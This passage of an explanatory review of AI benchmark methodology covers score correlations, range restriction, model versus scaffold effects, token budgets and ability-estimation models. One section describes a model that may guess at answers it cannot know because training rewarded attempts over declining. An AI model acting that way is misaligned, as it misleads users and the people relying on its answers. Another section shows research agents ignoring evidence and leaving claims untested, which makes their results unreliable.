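How closely scores on two benchmarks agree depends on which models are compared as well as which tests are chosen. On a public leaderboard of 4,576 open models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Among 188 models with more detailed public results, the correlation was −0.64.

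Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation among the 188 models in the smaller group was still −0.63 after they controlled for it. How models entered this group may matter more, since a disproportionate number of them are well known. Suppose that models become well known by being good at either mathematics or stories. A well-known model that is bad at one will then usually be good at the other, so the two scores can be negatively correlated among well-known models even if they aren't among models in general.

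The sign of the correlation determines how useful an average of the two scores is. If two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, no weighted average with positive weights can have a correlation above

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

with both of them. For ρ = 0.5 the limit is 0.87, so an average can represent both benchmarks well. For ρ = −0.64 it is 0.42, and a high average says little about either score.

### Academic tests and agent tests

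*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest apparent conflict with the general factor. It compared 12 models' published scores on academic and agent benchmarks. The academic tests covered knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems. The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench. The correlations between the two kinds of test were weak, and most were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had scores spread across 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

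However, the sample is small and some scores are missing. With 12 models and no true correlation, 95% of samples would show a correlation between about −0.58 and 0.58. The academic scores also come from the base version of each model, while the agent scores come from the instruct version, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. Much of the variation in agent scores could come from that later training.

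Another reason for the weak correlations is that most of the academic scores on MMLU and the mathematics test lay between 80 and 90, while scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60. When models barely differ on one test, their small differences there can't predict much about another test. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the correlation in a broad group is *r*, and a narrower group has *u* times the spread on the first test, the correlation in the narrower group should be

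*r*ᵤ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

This assumes that the relationship between the tests is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. Take the average correlation of 0.79 from Zhu's 12 benchmarks and suppose that a new group of models has only 0.3 times the spread:

*r*ᵤ = (0.79 × 0.3) / √(1 − 0.624 + 0.624 × 0.09) = 0.237 / 0.657 ≈ 0.36

The relationship between the tests is the same in both groups. The scatter around the line hasn't changed either, but the models now span a much shorter part of the line.

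Chance error can make the fall even larger. If error accounts for 5% of the variance on the first test in the broad group, the same amount of error accounts for 0.05/0.3², or 56%, of the variance in the narrow group.

If the true correlation were 0.36, a sample of 12 models could show a correlation anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.77. A slightly negative result in APTBench would therefore be compatible with a strong correlation across a wider range of models. But range restriction alone can't turn a positive correlation negative, so chance, selection or the different model versions must also help explain the negative results. The low correlation is the relevant one for a buyer comparing several leading models, whatever caused it.

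Qin and colleagues also found signs that models that score well on one agent benchmark tend to score well on others. Three Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and LongCat-Flash, each ranked near the top on more than one. The team then turned records of successful work by agents and people into multiple-choice and completion questions, such as choosing the next step in a repair or writing the next command. Many of these questions include thousands of words of context, but the model gives a single answer and never runs a tool. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with their instruct versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Questions that don't require a model to act as an agent can therefore predict agent scores, as Song and colleagues also found, though how well they do so depends on which questions are chosen.

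### Good tool use and wrong answers

Scores can also differ within a single task. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 403 earth science tasks to solve with weather data, satellite images, maps and simulators. Most tasks need five or six kinds of tool, and many reference solutions have 50 to 60 steps.

The benchmark gives each attempt two scores. The tool-use score compares the agent's calls with a reference solution. Choosing the right tools counts for 30% and giving the right arguments for 20%, and the rest covers things like the order of the calls. The answer score is the share of required results the agent got right. A number counts as right if it is within a tolerance set for that result.

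Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on both, with 59.2 for tool use and 22.9 for answers. The tool-use score gives credit for a partly correct procedure, while one wrong date can put every final number outside its tolerance, so the gap between the two scores isn't in itself a dissociation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 for tool use (48.1 against 45.0), but GPT-5.5 got more answers right (21.0% against 15.2%). Each lead is a little over twice its standard error, so either one is unlikely to be due to chance, though the comparison needs some caution because this pair was picked from 17 models. GPT-5.5 may be better at using what the tools return. It may also solve some tasks by a valid route that differs from the reference, in which case its tool-use score is too low.

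Nguyen and colleagues compared four measures of tool use with answer quality. All four correlated positively but modestly with it, from 0.19 for arguments to 0.36 for choosing the right tools. These figures presumably compare individual attempts. Across the 17 models' average scores, the correlation between overall tool use and correct answers is about 0.82. So models that use tools better tend to get more answers right, but good tool use on one task is weak evidence that the answer to that task is right.

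The correlation for arguments may be low partly because the benchmark checks arguments only in calls that it can match to the reference solution. An agent can therefore get a high argument score by making a few easy calls correctly and leaving out the rest. GPT-5.4 had the highest argument score of any model, 54.1%, but matched only 23.9% of the reference steps with a suitable tool.

The tool-use measures are more useful in combination. A formula that combined them to predict which attempts would be entirely correct ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a wrong tool in 27.5% of its failed tasks, while every model examined gave wrong argument values in at least 69.5% of its failed tasks. A test that checked only the choice of tool would miss many of the errors that led to wrong answers.

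### Research agents that ignore their evidence

An agent can also reach the right result through poor reasoning. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues used a software framework called Corral to test agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, followed a known procedure. Others, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution, required the agent to form and test hypotheses.

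They then labelled the steps in 626 records of the agents' work with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgement, and marked which steps drew on which. In 68% of the records, the agent collected at least one piece of evidence that it never used. In 53% it made a claim that it didn't test, and it changed its mind because of evidence against a hypothesis in only 26%. In one case, Claude was trying to identify a molecule and retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one. It then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list.

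Agents did best on tasks with known procedures, but they also left evidence unused most often on those tasks, in 82% of records, compared with 60% for tasks that required hypotheses. Claude, the best of the three models, left evidence unused in 81% of its records, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 35%. Unused evidence may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent reasons.

But the measure counts a record as faulty if it contains even one piece of unused evidence, so longer records are more likely to fail. If an agent has a 5% chance of leaving any given piece unused, it will leave at least one unused in 40% of records with 10 pieces and 79% of records with 30. Claude made more tool calls than the other models and collected more evidence, which could explain much of its high rate. Dividing the number of unused pieces by the number collected would give a fairer comparison.

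Unused evidence is also less of a problem when the procedure is known, because an agent following a standard simulation recipe may not need every number it sees. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the process still matters, because a right answer reached despite contrary evidence is weak evidence of how the agent will do on a new problem. On two of the tasks that needed hypotheses, identifying ions and working out molecular structures, the chance that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Success on the tasks with known procedures was therefore poor evidence that an agent could reliably investigate an unknown substance.

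Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the labels, including those for its own records, but it agreed with human experts on 95.7% of the labels they checked. The labels cover only what the agents wrote down, so they would miss any evidence an agent used without mentioning it.

### Basic cognitive tests

The study that produced the string puzzles adapted three psychological tests, each designed to isolate one mental ability, for ten models from 2025. In Raven's matrices, the model works out the rule behind a pattern and supplies the missing piece. In the second test, it looks for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid boxes already shown to be empty. In the third, it sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and must detect when the rule changes.

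The box test is the closest to tool use, because the agent has to keep track of how its own actions change what it should do next. The models received the full history of their moves, so they didn't need to remember them. Several still scored near zero on the hard version when they saw the boxes only as images. GPT-5's score in one image condition rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same boxes, so its low score came mainly from difficulty reading the images or using what they showed. Someone who saw only the first score could easily have mistaken this for a failure to track state.

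People got about 81% of the matrices right when they were shown as pictures but only 43% to 44% when they were strings of characters, while models did better with strings. Different groups of people did the picture and string versions, with only nine people in each string group, and the string puzzles weren't translations of the picture puzzles. Even so, benchmark designers can't assume that tasks people find easy will also be easy for models. This weakens one reason to treat a high GAIA score as a sign of general capability.

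Models' average scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on 11 general benchmarks, so general performance was a good guide to the overall result. For the picture version of the matrices alone, the correlation was only 0.09, but with ten models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. Picture scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, though only six models had taken both. The results suggest that visual reasoning was partly separate from these models' other abilities. Newer models may have closed the gap between text and images.

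### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Two models can be equally accurate, yet one may guess on questions it can't answer correctly while the other declines to answer them. This is a difference in tendency rather than skill, and an accuracy score doesn't show it.

Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 factual questions correctly. On the remaining 300, the first gives 180 wrong answers and declines to answer 120, while the second gives 30 wrong answers and declines 270. A benchmark that reports only the share of correct answers would score both models at 70%.

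Guessing rates are harder to compare between models that can answer different numbers of questions, because each rate then covers a different set of questions. A model that can answer more is left with harder questions, on which it may guess more or less often. The rate also doesn't show why a model guesses. The model may be unable to tell which questions it can't answer, or it may be able to tell but have learned that an attempt earns more reward than declining. Lv and colleagues suspected roughly the second explanation for the model they trained with reinforcement learning. If that explanation is right, a developer could change the rate without enabling the model to answer more questions correctly.

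A help-desk agent that guesses a missing order number could change another customer's order. But a model that guesses at facts may still ask the customer for an order number. One could test this directly by removing a necessary detail from τ-bench's customer scripts and counting how often the agent asks for it before making a tool call.

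## How much of the score belongs to the model

A benchmark always tests a model together with a scaffold, tools, a setting for how much to reason, and a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Changing any of these can change the score, although people usually attach the score to the model's name. A claim about the model therefore needs some way of separating its contribution from the rest.

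### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup. The figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The two setups keep different information between requests to the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference for an earlier version of the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The earlier version scored 62.7% for $26,000 in the standard setup and 99.9% for $19,000 in the adapted one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the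 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A near-perfect score evidently took both a stronger model and a better memory, since the same two features only tripled a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the software's role. The standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same software. The adapted score is a better guide to what a customer could get from OpenAI's own software.

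The setup also affects how much progress is visible. Between the two versions of Astra, the standard score rose by almost 8 points, while the adapted score could not rise any further.

### The basic item response model

To separate models from scaffolds across many agents, researchers use an item response model, which estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test takers together. The simplest kind, the Rasch model, gives each agent *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *b*ⱼ:

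P(agent *i* passes task *j*) = σ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from Ho and colleagues' index, applied to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The chance of passing a task is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded passes and failures.

If every agent attempts every task, this model ranks agents in the same order as their pass rates. To learn anything about models and scaffolds, researchers have to split each agent's ability into parts:

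θ = μ(model) + γ(scaffold) + δ(pair)

The pair effect δ is the part of a pair's ability that the usual effects of the model and the scaffold don't explain. Suppose that all tasks have difficulty 0, and that model A passes 73% of them in scaffold S and 82% in scaffold T. Its abilities are then 1.0 and 1.5, so T adds 0.5 more than S does. Model B passes 50% in S, so its ability there is 0. Without pair effects, B would have an ability of 0.5 in T and pass 62%. If it passes only 52%, T helps A more than it helps B.

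In this example, the better scaffold adds 0.5 to either model's ability, but this raises A's pass rate by 9 percentage points and B's by 12. Adding and subtracting raw pass rates would therefore produce an apparent pair effect even where none exists.

### How ability divides between models and scaffolds

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted this extended model to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, each covering all 500 tasks. The AI model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%.

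Bulut doesn't trust this split, because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a model and a scaffold appear only together and have a combined ability of 2, the results fit equally well whether the model contributes 2 and the scaffold 0, or the reverse. The statistical method then divides the credit mostly according to its assumptions about how much each kind of effect varies.

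Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a subset of 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold ran at least two models. The subset included 10 models and 10 scaffolds. Models now accounted for 81% of the variance, scaffolds for 14% and pairs for 5%. With so few models and scaffolds, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 54% to 93% for models and 2% to 39% for scaffolds.

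Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, gives firmer results because more of its models have been run in several scaffolds. Its organisers ask for five attempts per task and have run many models in their own scaffold, Terminus 2. Across 143 runs, the split was 88% for models, 8% for scaffolds and 4% for model-scaffold pairs, and the interval for models was only 82% to 93%. Bulut also estimated the models' effects without the Terminus 2 runs, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2, across 25 models.

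| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, models and scaffolds that cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

These shares depend on how different the models are. The 81% comes from estimated variances of 5.11 for models, 0.85 for scaffolds and 0.31 for pairs. Suppose a buyer is comparing models with only 0.3 times the standard deviation, the figure used earlier to illustrate range restriction. The models' variance falls to 5.11 × 0.3² = 0.46. If the other two variances stay the same, models account for 28% of the total, scaffolds for 52% and pairs for 19%. The choice of model therefore matters much less when all the options are good than when they include old and weak models.

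A factor that explains a small share of the variance can also make a noticeable difference. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold variance of 0.22 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% chance of passing to about 62%.

Part of the model effect that this method measures may come from memorization rather than skill. A model that has memorized published SWE-bench solutions can use them in any scaffold, so the resulting successes count toward the model effect.

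### Whether a scaffold helps every model equally

Ability would be simplest to estimate if no model worked unusually well or badly with a particular scaffold, because one could then add a model's ability to a scaffold's to predict how any combination would perform. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this approach works. It predicted which SWE-bench Verified tasks an untested combination would pass, using results for the same model and the same scaffold in other combinations. Given one success and one failure, the method ranked the success as likelier 93.0% of the time. A statistical model fitted to all the results, including those it was predicting, did so 94.9% of the time.

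But predicting from each task's average pass rate alone gave 85.2%, so much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. The additive method could predict well and still miss moderate effects specific to a model and scaffold pair. Ge and colleagues didn't estimate a term for these effects, and models in their Terminal-Bench data had run in only about three scaffolds each. They also warn that these effects may grow as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

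Bulut used the same Terminal-Bench data and found a small but statistically clear pair effect. The two results are compatible, because an effect that accounts for 4% of the variance hardly harms predictions. For Terminal-Bench runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs, Bulut's predicted pass rates were off by 4.1 percentage points on average. For SWE-bench combinations that nobody had run before, the error was 7.4 points. Using the average of the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold did not improve those predictions.

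*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the AgentBench team) reports much larger differences in individual cases. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The first and thirtieth entries on that leaderboard are only 8.8 points apart.

To test for effects specific to a model-scaffold pair, Liu and colleagues compared the gap between two scaffolds across two models. An agent from the software company EPAM beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, a change of 44. Six of nine such changes were statistically significant. In two cases the order of the scaffolds reversed. For example, EPAM's agent beat the scaffold Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did worse than it with GPT-4o.

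The tests allow for chance in the selection of tasks but not for differences between repeated runs, which can be large. Three submissions of EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263. Together with Bulut's pass rates, their figures imply that EPAM's agent led Agentless by only about 5 to 20 tasks with that model. If EPAM had made only the lowest-scoring submission, its agent would have trailed Agentless with both models, and the ranking would not have reversed.

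The order of models seems more stable than the order of scaffolds. Bulut found 15 cases where two models had run in the same two scaffolds. Which model scored higher depended on the scaffold in only two of those cases, and the gaps were small in both. None of these studies is a controlled experiment, though, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together and put different amounts of work into them.

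*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports results from agents that its researchers ran themselves. On a benchmark of web tasks, Claude models did better in one browsing scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark of reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. This matters for claims about general capability because the advantage of a scaffold written for one benchmark may not carry over to other work.

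The scaffold may also affect some parts of a job more than others. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, the numbers were about equally accurate across commercial scaffolds, but the overall pass rate varied.

A company can avoid these uncertainties by testing the combination it plans to use, and it may not need to run the whole benchmark. Bulut simulated a test that picks each new task so that its difficulty is as close as possible to the agent's estimated ability so far. After 25 tasks, the predicted pass rate differed from the full result by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the raw pass rate on 25 random tasks. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of a full SWE-bench Verified run at $350 to $500.

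### Whether the tools made the difference

A log can show that an agent called a tool and then succeeded, but this doesn't prove that the call helped. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which answer questions about images and can write code to edit an image or do a calculation. In one example, an agent had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph, and it wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the same photograph.

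Guo and colleagues compared each agent with two alternatives: the same agent told not to write code, and a model they trained on similar questions without tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one alternative. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These percentages are high partly because a problem counts if either alternative solves it, so each problem has two chances to be solved without tools. The table compares each agent only with itself, on questions where it called a tool.

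| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

About 15% of DeepEyesV2's successes on these questions (9.3 out of 61.6) were ones it missed without tools. But with tools it also lost about as many correct answers as it gained, so its accuracy barely changed. Some answers would probably change in both directions even if the agent took the same test twice.

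In another experiment, the researchers kept DeepEyesV2's tool calls but deleted the results. On questions about real-world scenes, 90% of its answers stayed right or stayed wrong. When they deleted the calls and kept the results, the figure was 83%, the same as with no tools. DeepEyesV2 apparently depended more on writing the call than on seeing the result. Thyme showed the opposite pattern slightly.

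The experiments show that these two agents rarely needed their tools on these benchmarks. The tools may still have contributed when the agents used them, because an agent may have two ways to reach an answer, as a person can add numbers on paper or with a calculator. The result also shouldn't be extended to tasks where a tool is the only source of information. The photograph of the glove contains the answer, but GPT-4o could not have worked out by reasoning alone which keyboards were in stock for Yusuf Rossi. Without tools, an agent in τ-bench's shop could do little better than the idle agent.

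### Scores at different token budgets

An agent may also fail because the evaluator stops it too soon. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended replacing single scores with curves that show how performance changes with the number of tokens an agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

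A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks. AISI found that a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first, which can make those tasks seem beyond their abilities. On the cybersecurity tasks, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

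The budget also affects comparisons between models, because newer models gained more from extra tokens. Over a year of releases, the estimated growth in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

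*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments. The main one tested six models on five benchmarks in the same simple scaffold, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In one condition, it learned whether each answer was right and stopped after the first correct one. In the other, it learned only that the system had saved its answer.

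Telling an agent when it is right makes repeated guessing much more effective. If each submission has an independent 10% chance of being correct, ten submissions give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. All the cybersecurity results came from tests with feedback, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked. A help-desk agent has no one to check its answers, and under the shop's policy it can't try a second exchange. The condition without feedback is closer to that job but still differs, because agents could submit further answers.

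### Reasoning effort

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering or acting. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher settings for four models from 2025. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

The paper's abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons that weren't ties would show a decline by chance. The result is therefore evidence that more effort didn't reliably help, but only weak evidence that it did harm. The higher setting also allowed the Claude models just 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while AISI's experiments allowed 16,000 per model call.

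Newer models have gained more consistently from extra reasoning. In *OccuBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks in simulated workplaces, GPT-5.2 scored 54.7% with no reasoning and 82.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at maximum. Claude led by 15.5 points at the lowest settings tested and trailed by 8.4 at the highest. The comparison is imperfect because the lowest settings weren't equivalent, but a ranking of these two models would mean little without stating the effort level. On *MBABench-2.0*, Anthropic's more recent Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 86.9 at low effort to 90.1 at maximum.

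An agent may fail tasks at a higher reasoning setting that it passed at a lower one, even when its total score improves. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found such losses on agent benchmarks, including in a comparison where the agent solved 16 more tasks overall at the higher setting. Some of these losses may be due to chance. Running each task several times at both settings would show which tasks the extra reasoning made harder.

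## Estimating separate abilities from task results

The item response models described so far give each agent one overall ability, even when they split it between the model and the scaffold, so they can't distinguish the two agents in the earlier five-ability example. Both passed about 77% of tasks, but one had a serious weakness. Other methods start from a description of what each task demands and estimate which abilities would produce the observed passes and failures. For example, an agent that passes long tasks with few tools but fails short tasks with many similar tools is probably weaker at choosing tools than at planning.

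### Whether one strength makes up for another weakness

These methods need a rule for how abilities combine. In an offsetting model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, as when an agent that doesn't remember a fact looks it up. In an all-required model, the agent has to meet every demand, so a help-desk agent with a perfect plan still fails if it calls the wrong tool.

Suppose a task demands planning at level *b*₁ and tool selection at level *b*₂, and an agent has abilities θ₁ and θ₂. With σ as the S-shaped function used before, the two rules are

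offsetting: P(pass) = σ((θ₁ − *b*₁) + (θ₂ − *b*₂))

all-required: P(pass) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

The table compares two agents on a task where both demands are 0.

| Agent | Planning | Tool selection | Offsetting | All-required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| B | 3 | −1 | 88% | 26% |

In the offsetting model, agents A and B have the same chance of success because their abilities have the same total. B's chance is half of A's in the all-required model, because B's excellent planning doesn't help it pick the right tool.

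Researchers can tell which rule is right only from agents that, like B, are much better at one ability than the other. If every agent is about equally good at both, a researcher can adjust the difficulties and the steepness of the curve until both rules fit the results almost equally well. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so public leaderboards contain few very uneven agents and are poor data for choosing between the rules.

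### How a measurement layout works

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, estimate an agent's abilities from that agent's results alone. Their method uses a measurement layout, a diagram of how task features and abilities together determine the chance of success. Their simpler example covers 68 entrants and 69 tasks from a competition in which programs moved through a simulated 3D arena to reach a reward.

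1. *Task features.* The researchers record how far away the reward is, how small it is, and whether it starts in front of the agent, beside it or behind it.
2. *Abilities.* They give each agent an unknown navigation ability, on the same scale as distance, and an unknown visual ability, on the same scale as size. They also allow for a left or right bias and for random noise.
3. *Margins.* For each task they subtract the demand from the ability, and σ turns this margin into a chance of meeting the demand.
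4. *Combination.* They multiply the chances for navigation and vision, because steering well is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. This is an all-required rule.
5. *Inference.* They start by treating every ability level in the allowed range as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to favour the levels that best explain the agent's results.

The entrant Juohmaru reached the reward in 54% of tasks, and its estimated abilities were 2.50 for navigation and 0.92 for vision. If a reward is straight ahead at distance 2, with a visual demand of 0.5, Juohmaru's chance of reaching it, ignoring noise, is σ(2.50 − 2) × σ(0.92 − 0.5) = 0.62 × 0.60, or about 38%. Starting the same reward behind the agent multiplies the distance by 1.5 and lowers the chance to about 23%. The navigation estimate has a standard deviation of 1.08, so these predictions are rough.

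Burden and colleagues also predicted results on tasks they had left out of the inference. For entrants that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, the layout predicted these results better than the agent's average success rate did. Outside that range there was less variation to explain, and the layout's formulas may also have limited its accuracy. As printed, they give an agent with the best possible vision at most an 87% chance of reaching even the largest reward, although several entrants succeeded 99% of the time.

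### Separating object permanence from navigation and memory

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. An agent that fails to fetch a hidden reward may lack object permanence, but it may also have forgotten where the reward was or be unable to climb the ramp in front of it.

A simplified calculation shows how other tasks help identify the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having each of three abilities (object permanence, memory and navigation). It passes a task 90% of the time if it has every ability the task needs, and 10% of the time otherwise. If it fails one task that needs all three, the probability that it lacks object permanence rises only to 56%. If it then passes a task that needs only memory and another that needs only navigation, the probability rises to 78%.

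Burden and colleagues used 2,188 tasks, most of which didn't require object permanence. In one kind of task, a reward drops behind one of three barriers, and the agent must choose a ramp, which it can't climb back up. Control versions keep the ramps but leave the reward visible. An agent that fails both versions probably has trouble with ramps, while one that fails only when the reward is hidden probably has trouble with memory or object permanence.

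The layout included seven abilities. For object permanence, the demand was how long the reward stayed hidden multiplied by the number of places it could be. Memory had a separate margin based only on time. The layout multiplied the two results because an agent can't use object permanence if it forgets the hiding place.

To test the method, one team invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities and simulated their results. A second team, which didn't know the designs, inferred the abilities and described each agent. About 75% of the descriptions were correct. The second team also distinguished two agents with similar total scores. It correctly identified one that succeeded at random on 50% of tasks and another that succeeded on 53% because it could do nearly everything except avoid lava.

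The table gives the typical error for each ability on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers the 13 agents whose designs used only features in the layout.

| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents that fit the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Moving on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Avoiding lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Using platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
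| Using ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.28 for object permanence seems large, because always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if true abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough, since the agents' abilities weren't spread evenly. Much of the error came from agents whose behaviour depended on something the layout left out. For instance, one agent had object permanence only in the three-barrier tasks. The layout didn't record the type of task, so it attributed the agent's other failures partly to weak object permanence and partly to trouble with platforms.

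The method failed completely with two "fraudster" agents, which simply went to where they had last seen the reward. They succeeded on 99% and 94% of tasks, and the second team credited both with object permanence. Thirty-six control tasks did expose the habit. In these, the lights go out while the reward rolls behind a barrier, and an agent that heads for the last place it saw the reward falls into lava. But 36 failures had little influence among more than 2,000 results, and the layout had no node for the habit. The monkey Rb's distance rule would have been just as hard to detect if the experimenters had averaged a few off-centre trials with thousands of ordinary ones. Researchers who use a statistical model still need good controls, and they have to give those controls enough weight.

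### Eighteen scales for any text question

An expert has to design each measurement layout for a particular set of tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AgentRobustBench, tried to avoid this with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that uses general scales that apply to any text question. *Nature* published their study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, in April 2026.

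Each of 18 rubrics rates one kind of demand that a question makes, on a scale from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved. It may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

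GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek on all the questions.

To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, they take the questions at each level of that scale and discard any that make a higher demand of another kind. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B. The model got 62% of these questions right. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 question would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but the curve would stay the same because the model's success rate at each level wouldn't change.

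This procedure can still count a failure against the wrong ability. Suppose a question rates 4 for mathematics and 3 for law. A model with no legal knowledge will probably fail it, but the failure counts against its mathematics, and the analysis of law leaves the question out because mathematics is the higher demand. A measurement layout would account for both demands together.

The ratings also show whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly all the other scales, so a model can fail it for many reasons. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't show how far the ability extends. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because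 the demands differ.

### Predicting success on unseen benchmarks

If the scales describe something general, they should help predict results on benchmarks not used to build the predictor. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model using only the 18 demand levels and the guessing score. They compared these predictors with ones based on word embeddings, which represent the words in a question as lists of numbers, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text. The table shows how often each method ranked a success above a failure, averaged across models with more weight on the more capable ones.

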